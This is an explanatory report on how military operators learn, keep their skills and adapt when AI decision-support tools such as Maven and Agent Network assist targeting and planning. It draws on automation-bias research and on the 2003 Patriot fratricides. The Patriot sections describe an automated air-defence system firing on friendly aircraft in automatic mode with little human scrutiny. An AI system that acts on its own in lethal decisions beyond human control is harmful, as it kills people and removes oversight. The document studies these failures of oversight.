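# How military operators learn and adapt when AI is part of their decisions

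## What does a person do in a military decision loop that includes AI?

Armed forces now use software to do part of the work of finding targets, summarising intelligence and drafting plans, while people judge what it produces. Researchers draw on psychology, military training and human-factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) to examine whether operators who mostly check a machine's output still learn from experience, keep the skills they had, and cope when the enemy, the situation or the software changes. Few researchers have followed soldiers long enough to answer this directly, so much of the evidence comes from other professions and from students.

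A *decision loop* is the repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding, acting and seeing the result. The best-known military version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which Colonel John Boyd introduced. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show where software is used. In the observe and orient phases, programs sort raw intelligence and combine scattered data into a picture of the situation. In the decide phase, they generate and rank possible courses of action.

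Programs that do this are *decision-support systems*: software that analyses data and offers a recommendation which a person can accept or reject. They are older than the current interest in AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and a navigator could redo the sum on paper. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. Someone who wants to check one of these has to compare its output with other evidence, because there is no working to redo. (Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the word "support": they use the term without assuming that the software helps.)

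### What is in service in late 2026

The main American system for combat decisions is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir, a US software company, develops. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. It is named after Project Maven, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the Pentagon's first flagship AI initiative.

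Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October a new licence opened Maven to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO and Ukrainian forces use it too, and Poland's defence ministry intends to buy it, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

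Maven's largest reported use so far is in the war against Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Terrill reports that officials claim to have used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both figures are officials' claims about output, and they don't show how many proposed targets people rejected, how long anyone looked at each one, or how often the software had labelled the target correctly.

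GenAI.mil is a different sort of tool, a portal where military and civilian staff use commercial language models, which generate text in response to written requests. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, while a contract dispute kept out Anthropic's Claude. The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. Its weekly use had passed two million people by late September, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Most of this use has little to do with targeting. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, that the typical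 jobs are routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published terms rule out "high-stakes automated decisions".

Agent Network is the newest and least settled of the three. It consists of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task without a fresh instruction for each. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply it, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office,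 or CDAO, runs it with three regional commands. The CDAO's website says Agent Network covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. It launched on 25 June 2026 but is not yet fully fielded. The CDAO describes a phased project, with the first targeting agents due within a year. In November the office became the Super Intelligence Office, and existing programmes continue under the new name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

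### From sensor data to an approved target

This section uses the invented example of a truck-mounted missile launcher parked under trees beside a road. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the stages of targeting as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, and software can play a part in each. Procedures differ between countries and much of the detail is secret, so the account below is a composite.

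Designation starts before anyone has looked at the truck. Drone video and satellite images arrive faster than analysts can watch them. A computer-vision model, trained on large numbers of images, marks the truck as a probable launcher and raises an alert. In MetaConstellation, another Palantir product that Wood and colleagues describe, users write the rules that trigger such alerts. So a person has already helped decide what gets flagged, though perhaps weeks earlier and on another shift. The analyst on duty opens the alert and decides whether it deserves more time.

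To identify the truck, the analyst must determine what it is and whose it is. The software can retrieve earlier images of the spot, intercepted communications and written reports, and some systems accept questions in plain English. The analyst compares this material with the picture and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a mobile crane, or a hostile one, such as a decoy. The analyst then considers what destroying the truck would achieve and what stands near it. The software maps roads, buildings and friendly units, and the analyst judges which of them matter.

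If the truck drives off, the software follows it from frame to frame. When the truck comes out from under a bridge, an operator checks that the marker is still on the same vehicle.

During vetting, software can estimate what a given weapon would do to the truck and its surroundings, a calculation militaries call weaponeering. Intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the evidence, the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. A commander with the right authority then approves the strike, refuses it, or sends the file back. Officials stress this last step in their statements. The Department of War says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

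At the end of the chain, the commander chooses among trucks that passed vetting. The vetting team sees trucks that an analyst forwarded, and the analyst sees mainly trucks that the model flagged. If the model misses a launcher, it may never reach any of them for a decision.

### From a commander's intent to a chosen plan

Planning is slower and involves more writing. Suppose a commander wants a bridge held for three days so that another force can cross. This is the commander's intent, which states the purpose and the result but not the method. A person provides the intent in this example, as in official accounts of the new tools.

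The staff then update their running estimates. A running estimate is a staff section's current judgement of its own area, such as what the enemy can do or how long the fuel will last. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, calls it the basic unit of staff work and recommends introducing AI there first, because much of the work is collecting and reconciling reports. Software can collect the reports and keep the numbers current, but the officer in charge of the section still has to say what they mean for the bridge.

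The next step is to develop courses of action, which are rival outline plans. Planners enter the constraints (troops, fuel, time, risks that the commander has ruled out), and the software generates options and ranks them. Scale AI is building planning agents for the Pentagon. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the company, describes agents that will run thousands of simulations overnight to test each option, though this is a design goal and not a result.

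The planners then look for flaws in the options. In an Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base, experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some machine-drafted options unworkable. In the bridge example, the flaw might be a road too weak for tanks, or an assumption that the enemy will come from the same side as last time. Finally, the commander compares the remaining options, picks one and decides how much risk to accept. A language model can help draft the supporting documents, within the limits of its clearance.

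The essay in War on the Rocks sums up the officer's new job as interrogating the analysis instead of building it. The change bears on *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A planner who puts together the fuel estimate by hand finds out along the way which depot reports late and which figure is somebody's guess. A planner who receives the estimate complete can find out the same things, but only by asking, and has to realise that there is something to ask about. (This is an inference from how the work is organised. No experiment stands behind it here.)

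### Approving and supervising

In both examples, a person is *in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until someone approves. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts unless someone stops it, as when an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile while its crew watches. These terms describe whether the system needs permission to act, but little of what the person does day to day.

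Engineers use the term *supervisory control* for work in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) covers a current example, which the command's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described at a conference on 12 October. Human teams at US Army Cyber Command check the AI agents' work daily and have the agents retrained where necessary, while headquarters continues to decide which tasks an agent may do alone. Eubank said that all of the work has a human in the loop for now, so these soldiers are both supervisors and approvers.

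The same can hold in targeting. A commander who approves forty files that software helped to assemble is in the loop for every strike, but may still spend most of the shift monitoring a process. The two accounts of Agent Network can therefore both be true, although the official release describes commanders as in charge of every decision and MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes people in "supervisory roles". Tadross and Jonker present the trend as a move from in the loop to on the loop.

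### Relying too much and too little

A person who checks an AI's recommendations can fall into *automation bias*, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues separate errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. An analyst who forwards a mobile crane as a launcher because the screen labels it one has made an error of commission. If the analyst never searches the next valley because the system raised no alert there, they risk an error of omission.

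*Algorithm aversion*, the rejection of automated advice that is reliable enough to accept, can also lead to deaths. The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Armed forces want *calibrated reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. This is harder than being sceptical, as an invented example shows. Suppose software sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and non-launchers and gets 90 right. An analyst who accepts every label also scores 90. A more sceptical colleague overrules 20 labels and catches 8 of the 10 errors, but the other 12 labels were correct, so the score drops to 86. If the colleague had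 overruled only 10 labels, the same 8 errors and 2 correct ones, the score would have been 96. One can therefore learn very little from how often people overrule a system without knowing which cases they picked. The raw score also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a commander may well prefer to miss a few real launchers than to bomb one crane mistaken for a launcher.

### Performance, skill and the ability to adapt

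Claims that AI makes a force "better" usually refer to current performance with the tool, using measures such as targets per day, minutes per plan, or the share of plans that would work. Skill without the tool and the ability to adapt when conditions change are separate from this performance, and a person can have any one of the three without the others.

With the software running, the planners at the bridge might produce three workable options in an hour. If the network then fails, they have only a map, a radio and a notebook. Their success with the software doesn't show whether they have the skill to plan without it. The essay in War on the Rocks warns of a staff that has lost the habit of planning without machines, but it gives no data on how often this happens.

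Now suppose that the network still works and the screens look normal, but the enemy has started using decoys and false signals. The planners need to notice that the picture no longer matches the battlefield, work out why, and change their method. Being able to plan on paper may help, but it is a different ability, since an officer can carry out the paper drill perfectly against an enemy who no longer behaves as the drill assumes. The software may be least useful at this point. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

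Psychologists distinguish *routine expertise*, the reliable performance of known tasks under expected conditions, from *adaptive expertise*, the ability to handle situations for which the drills and the system were not prepared. Armies need a great deal of routine expertise, and it is no less valuable. Keeping a fuel estimate accurate, for example, is mostly routine work. Combat veterans tend to worry more about adaptive expertise. Speaking from experience rather than measured data, retired Navy SEAL commander Jon Macaskill told Military Times that the picture one thinks one has and the real picture "can drift apart in minutes".

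The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill. Any time saved will be obvious immediately, but someone would have to test Marines who have only ever used the application to learn whether they could compile the report by hand or would notice that the application had gone wrong.

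## How do people learn from decisions, and what changes when AI makes a recommendation first?

Marines who file reports through Maven will learn something from repeating the work, but to learn from a decision, a person has to expect a result, act on that expectation, and find out soon whether it was right. For example, a planner might expect a convoy to burn 9,000 litres of fuel, send that amount, and hear the next morning that it burned 11,000. The planner then knows the estimate was 2,000 litres too low and still remembers the reasoning behind it. Without a forecast, the planner would have had nothing to compare the 11,000 with, and if the figure had arrived three months later, the planner would have forgotten the reasoning. Psychologists call information about whether a past decision was right *outcome feedback*.

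### The error-correction rule

Researchers often describe this kind of learning with a short equation, a version of which appears in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × surprise

Suppose an analyst believes the software is right 90% of the time when it labels a vehicle a launcher, so the old estimate is 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) The outcome is 1 if the vehicle was a launcher and 0 if it wasn't, and the surprise is the outcome minus the old estimate. The analyst approves a strike, and later imagery shows a wrecked crane, so the surprise is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

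The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single result moves the estimate. At a rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.81. If the vehicle had been a launcher, the surprise would have been only 0.1, and the estimate would have risen to 0.91. A higher learning rate helps an analyst adjust more quickly to a new enemy trick, but it also means that one fluke can mislead them more.

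If no result arrives, there is no surprise to put into the equation, so the estimate stays at 0.9 whether the software is right 99% or 60% of the time.

The rule is a simplification because it tracks one number and doesn't explain why the crane looked like a launcher. People also don't give all results the same weight. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports experiments in which people learned more from good results than from bad ones when they had chosen the option themselves. When they were also shown what the other option would have brought, they learned more from its bad results than from its good ones. Both habits favour the belief that one chose well. These were laboratory choices, not military ones, but a reviewer with the same habits would be slow to lower that 0.9.

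### When experience produces skill

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies decide when they have no time to compare options. They expected each commander to weigh two options, but the commanders usually came up with only one. A commander recognised the fire as similar to earlier ones, thought of a response that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building. If the response had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and considered another only if no adjustment would work. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), researchers have since found it in military command and control too.

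When a commander imagines how an action will play out, he is making a prediction, and he soon sees from the fire whether it was right. Over a decade, he can learn many patterns this way without ever sitting down to study them.

Klein's co-author, Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career showing how often confident judgement fails. The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that skilled intuition develops only where the environment offers valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and where people get long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specific conditions.

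Kahneman and Klein class war with poker, as a setting that can offer valid cues because good moves reliably improve the odds, even though they don't guarantee any one result. But expertise varies among the jobs inside a headquarters. They cite a review by James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members perform poorly. A photo interpreter who identifies a truck as a launcher can often check against a sharper image the same day, while an analyst who explains why the enemy parked it there may never find out whether the explanation was right.

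Feeling sure does not help people tell these cases apart. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt the same conviction with each new candidate. This is a recollection, not an experiment, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence here from inside an army.

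Robin Hogarth, who also studied judgement, added that experience can teach the wrong lesson. He called a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and *wicked* if it is poor, misleading or missing. In his best-known example, an early twentieth-century New York physician had a reputation for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

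Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. They call the environment wicked when the two differ systematically. In their main example, a personnel manager wants to know how well a test predicts performance at work. The manager never sees how low scorers would have done, because the firm doesn't hire them. The pool of applicants may have changed without the manager noticing. If the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, the recruits' success makes the test look better than it is. A larger sample may not fix any of these problems.

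Similar problems arise in targeting. Nobody strikes the trucks that reviewers reject. The enemy may also have switched to decoys since the reviewers formed their habits. If commanders send drones to the valleys that the software flags, the drones will find more launchers there than in unwatched valleys, and the software will seem to have been right.

### What changes when the label is already on the screen

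In the example of the truck under the trees, an analyst working without the software watches the video, notices a long vehicle with odd proportions, and thinks "launcher". With the software, the label appears before the analyst has looked properly. The analyst may still form their own view, but the job can go ahead without it.

Suppose the truck turns out to be a crane. An analyst who had judged it a launcher by its length now has a reason to distrust length as a cue. One who accepted the label learns mainly that the software can be wrong about trucks like this one. That is useful, because it improves the analyst's *mental model*, the working idea that a user has of what a system does and where it fails. It won't help much on the day the software is unavailable and the analyst has to tell trucks from cranes. (Designers can have the analyst enter a judgement before the label appears, though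 this takes back some of the time that the software saves.)

The analyst also practises less. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control while people stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute because trainees who never apply it probably won't understand or remember much. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. In Bainbridge's account, a practised operator who has spent long enough only monitoring may become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

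Bainbridge thought that advice from a computer had a similar drawback, because the person who follows it gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". It is also hard to keep exercising one's own judgement alongside the machine's. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and they also had to check the computer's output.

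Her paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how much skill people lose in practice. But she gave a reason why the loss might stay hidden for years. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and their successors would not have. She thought skill also matters to the operators themselves. At one plant she knew of, they went back to running things by hand at night unless a manager was there. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her paper three decades later and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

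A person who only checks an AI's recommendations may also lose track of the current situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early form of AI that works from stored rules, and studied what happened when it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and the researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. They measured how people recovered from a failure, not what people learn over months in a job.

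People can perform better with some automation than entirely by hand. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports an experiment in which 30 university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation. The students let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand. They dealt with the most when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. The paper also describes a "passive information processor" who watches what another controller does and accepts or rejects it, which is close to a target reviewer's job. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that situation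 awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, so handing over a choice doesn't always leave people less aware, at least in short laboratory tasks.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, extend the worry to senior commanders. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly exercising their own judgement, and that habitually deferring to software replaces that practice. Their argument is theoretical but fits what Kahneman and Klein say about practice. Testing it would require following officers through their careers.

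### A narrower view and an unclear result

The software also changes which cases a person sees. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, observes that complex military systems have increasingly shielded their users from large amounts of data, partly by design. An analyst who opens only alerts sees one suspicious truck after another and has little to compare them with, because they haven't spent a week watching empty roads and learning what an ordinary one looks like at six in the morning.

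People who work with raw material learn some things that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A display based on that literature would have left those cues out.

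Even when operators learn the result of a decision, it may not show whether the decision was good. A person can check the label "tank" against the sensor data, as Pfaff (2026) notes in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, but a plan is harder to judge. It may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a spurious correlation. Commanders had this problem long before AI, but it may be new that the staff who receive a finished plan didn't make the assumptions in it. If the enemy doesn't appear at a bridge as predicted, they may not know which assumption to revise.

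### Nobody strikes a rejected target

For a reviewer who approves or rejects proposed targets, what comes back depends on the decision as well as on the truth.

| | The truck is a launcher | The truck is a crane |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Imagery after the strike may confirm it | Wreckage or reports from the ground may reveal the error |
| **Reviewer rejects** | The launcher drives away, and if it fires later, people may not connect it with this decision | Nothing happens |

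Reviewers who reject a model's recommendation usually aren't told whether they were right. They also get no feedback about any launcher the model failed to flag.

A mistaken habit can last a long time in these conditions. For example, a reviewer who once approved a strike on a crane near a quarry might then reject every vehicle near a quarry, and wouldn't find out if some of them were launchers. Hogarth and colleagues include this pattern among their examples. They call it the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never learn whether it was typical.

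There is evidence that people cope with missing feedback better than this suggests. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, gave people selective feedback in a simple decision task and found that their performance did not suffer. The participants had used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than merely storing the outcomes they saw. Three later experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), support the same explanation.

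Filling in missing results from general knowledge should work well as long as that knowledge is correct. If the enemy has never hidden launchers near quarries, a reviewer could reasonably assume that each rejected vehicle there was a crane. Once the enemy starts hiding launchers there, the reviewer will count some missed launchers as correct rejections. The laboratory tasks had no opponent trying to cause such errors. A unit could recover some of the missing results by using a drone to watch a random sample of rejected vehicles, but the drone would then be unavailable for other work.

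### How often does each kind of error show itself?

Missing feedback causes a problem when software improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reviewer approves N = 100 nominations (proposed targets) a day, of which a share e = 2% are wrong. Only a share f = 20% of these errors are ever discovered. The errors are split evenly among k = 10 kinds, such as cranes mistaken for launchers, decoys mistaken for real targets, or markers that jumped to another vehicle under a bridge.

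The reviewer approves 100 × 0.02 = 2 wrong nominations a day and hears about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of them. With ten kinds, each kind comes to light 0.04 times a day. The average wait between two sightings of the same kind is therefore:

k / (N × e × f) = 10 / (100 × 0.02 × 0.2) = 25 days

If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2% and nothing else changes, reviewers will learn more slowly how it fails, because the average wait to see a given kind of error rises to 250 days. If errors come to light at random, a reviewer on a 180-day tour has nearly an even chance of never seeing a given kind, and can expect to see only about five of the ten. With the older model, the chance of never seeing a given kind was below one in a thousand.

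It is still the better system, because it lets through one wrong approval every five days instead of two a day. But the reviewer who has to catch the remaining errors has hardly ever seen one. Bainbridge also cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Trainers can provide some of the missing practice by planting errors in exercises.

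Two of the assumptions make the wait seem shorter than it is likely to be. Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across kinds, and a kind that makes up 1% of errors instead of 10% would take ten times as long to reappear. The calculation also covers only wrong approvals. For wrong rejections, f is close to zero, and the wait has no upper limit.

### The case that AI helps people learn

By the same formula, if ten reviewers with the better model share every error that comes to light, N rises to 1,000 and the wait falls from 250 days back to 25. Software makes this sharing easier because it can store each recommendation with the reviewer's decision and show both to people on other shifts. It can also prompt an operator to photograph a struck site again within hours, which would speed up feedback and might raise f. If every error came to light, a reviewer working alone would wait 50 days instead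 of 250.

Computers can also supply practice cases. Hogarth and colleagues report experiments in which people worked on probability problems that most people get wrong. Those who could run a simulation and watch the outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers and were confident in them. A simulation can show what follows from every option, including those a person would have turned down, so it can fill in the bottom row of the table. However, its results are only as accurate as its makers' understanding of the enemy, and the evidence comes from probability problems, not targeting.

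Some of the lost experience arguably taught people little. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the rest showed no clear difference. Where cues are weak and results noisy, people learn little from long practice, and a formula has an advantage because it applies the same weak cues consistently. An army that automates such a task may lose little skill. For some other tasks, practice can be unnecessary. Kahn notes that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely than they can. She adds that, in a perfect world, AI could leave people more time for higher-level choices, such as whether a strike complies with the law of war.

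These benefits depend on how an army uses its records. Kahneman's experience suggests that statistics alone may not shake a person's confidence in the next case, so showing an analyst a picture of the crane they approved may affect their confidence more than a monthly error rate would. A log of recommendations and clicks doesn't provide outcome feedback until someone finds out what the truck was.

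## What happened when Patriot crews became supervisors of an automated system?

Long before Maven, US Army soldiers were checking identifications made by Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The Army fielded it in January 1984, and crews got little feedback from combat on its mistakes. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew watches radar tracks on a screen. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

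The fullest insider's account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which John Hawley calls "a mostly personal story". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Official inquiries support much of what he describes, though accounts of one of the shoot-downs conflict.

### An automatic mode built for another war

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software tracks objects, identifies them and ranks the threats, but an operator must authorise the shot. Switching to automatic mode moves the crew from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because the software then fires unless an operator stops it.

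An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once a person had given permission, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable, because little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than missing a warhead.

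Patriot works at lower altitudes, where both enemy missiles and friendly aircraft fly. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, suggested that the borrowed logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could steer it. When the Army fielded Patriot, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in a massive Cold War attack.

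### What the Army learned from the Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, which are crude ballistic missiles. Engineers had already upgraded Patriot to intercept such weapons, but the interception was too fast and complex for a person to direct, so crews switched the system to automatic. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army did not doubt its success. In Hawley's account, the Army's self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

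The experience was a poor basis for that trust. Good results against Scuds are evidence that the software can handle Scuds, but not much evidence that it can tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war, which would have been better evidence on that question. But no aircraft were lost in those near misses, and the Army did not act on the reports.

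After the war, the Army put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that applied the research on automation to air defence, and he urged the developers of Patriot's software and training to be cautious with automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

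### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It was beginning its descent at about 18,000 feet when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator.

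The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), attributed much of the accident to the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in service around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

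If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

They also had few ways to check the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had not loaded the codes for one type of IFF query. A reply to the other type would have prevented the shot, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without alerting the aircrew.

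### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Commanders now wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired at anything. They left the system in automatic mode but had their units put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. This gave the decision to fire back to people, but it also meant that carrying out a routine order to ready a launcher could now fire a missile.

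In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it began searching with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

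An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a different account of the event, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. In Hawley's account, a commander misunderstood what his own order would do, and a clearer display of the mode might have saved the pilot. In the other, an operator accepted bad advice, which is a plain case of automation bias. The two accounts may describe different people in the same chain of command, but the public record doesn't settle it.

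The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, which Hawley puts down to luck.

### Two mistakes, two error rates

American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the main phase of the war, by Hawley's count in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It called the missile defence as a whole "a substantial success".

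Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. One can therefore calculate the error rate in two ways:

- per friendly sortie: 2 / 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000
- per Patriot engagement: 2 / 11, or about 18%

The engagement rate is closer than the sortie rate to what a crew needs to know when the screen labels something a hostile missile and they have a minute to decide. The sortie rate makes the system look extremely safe. The two rates differ so much because real missiles were rare. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and if Iraq had fired 200 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up only 1% of engagements. A crew that trusted the label would then have been right far more often, even though the software was the same.

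The Defense Science Board similarly pointed out that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field, including those of allies, could potentially observe friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very unlikely failure could therefore be expected to happen eventually.

### Boredom, panic and rote drills

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

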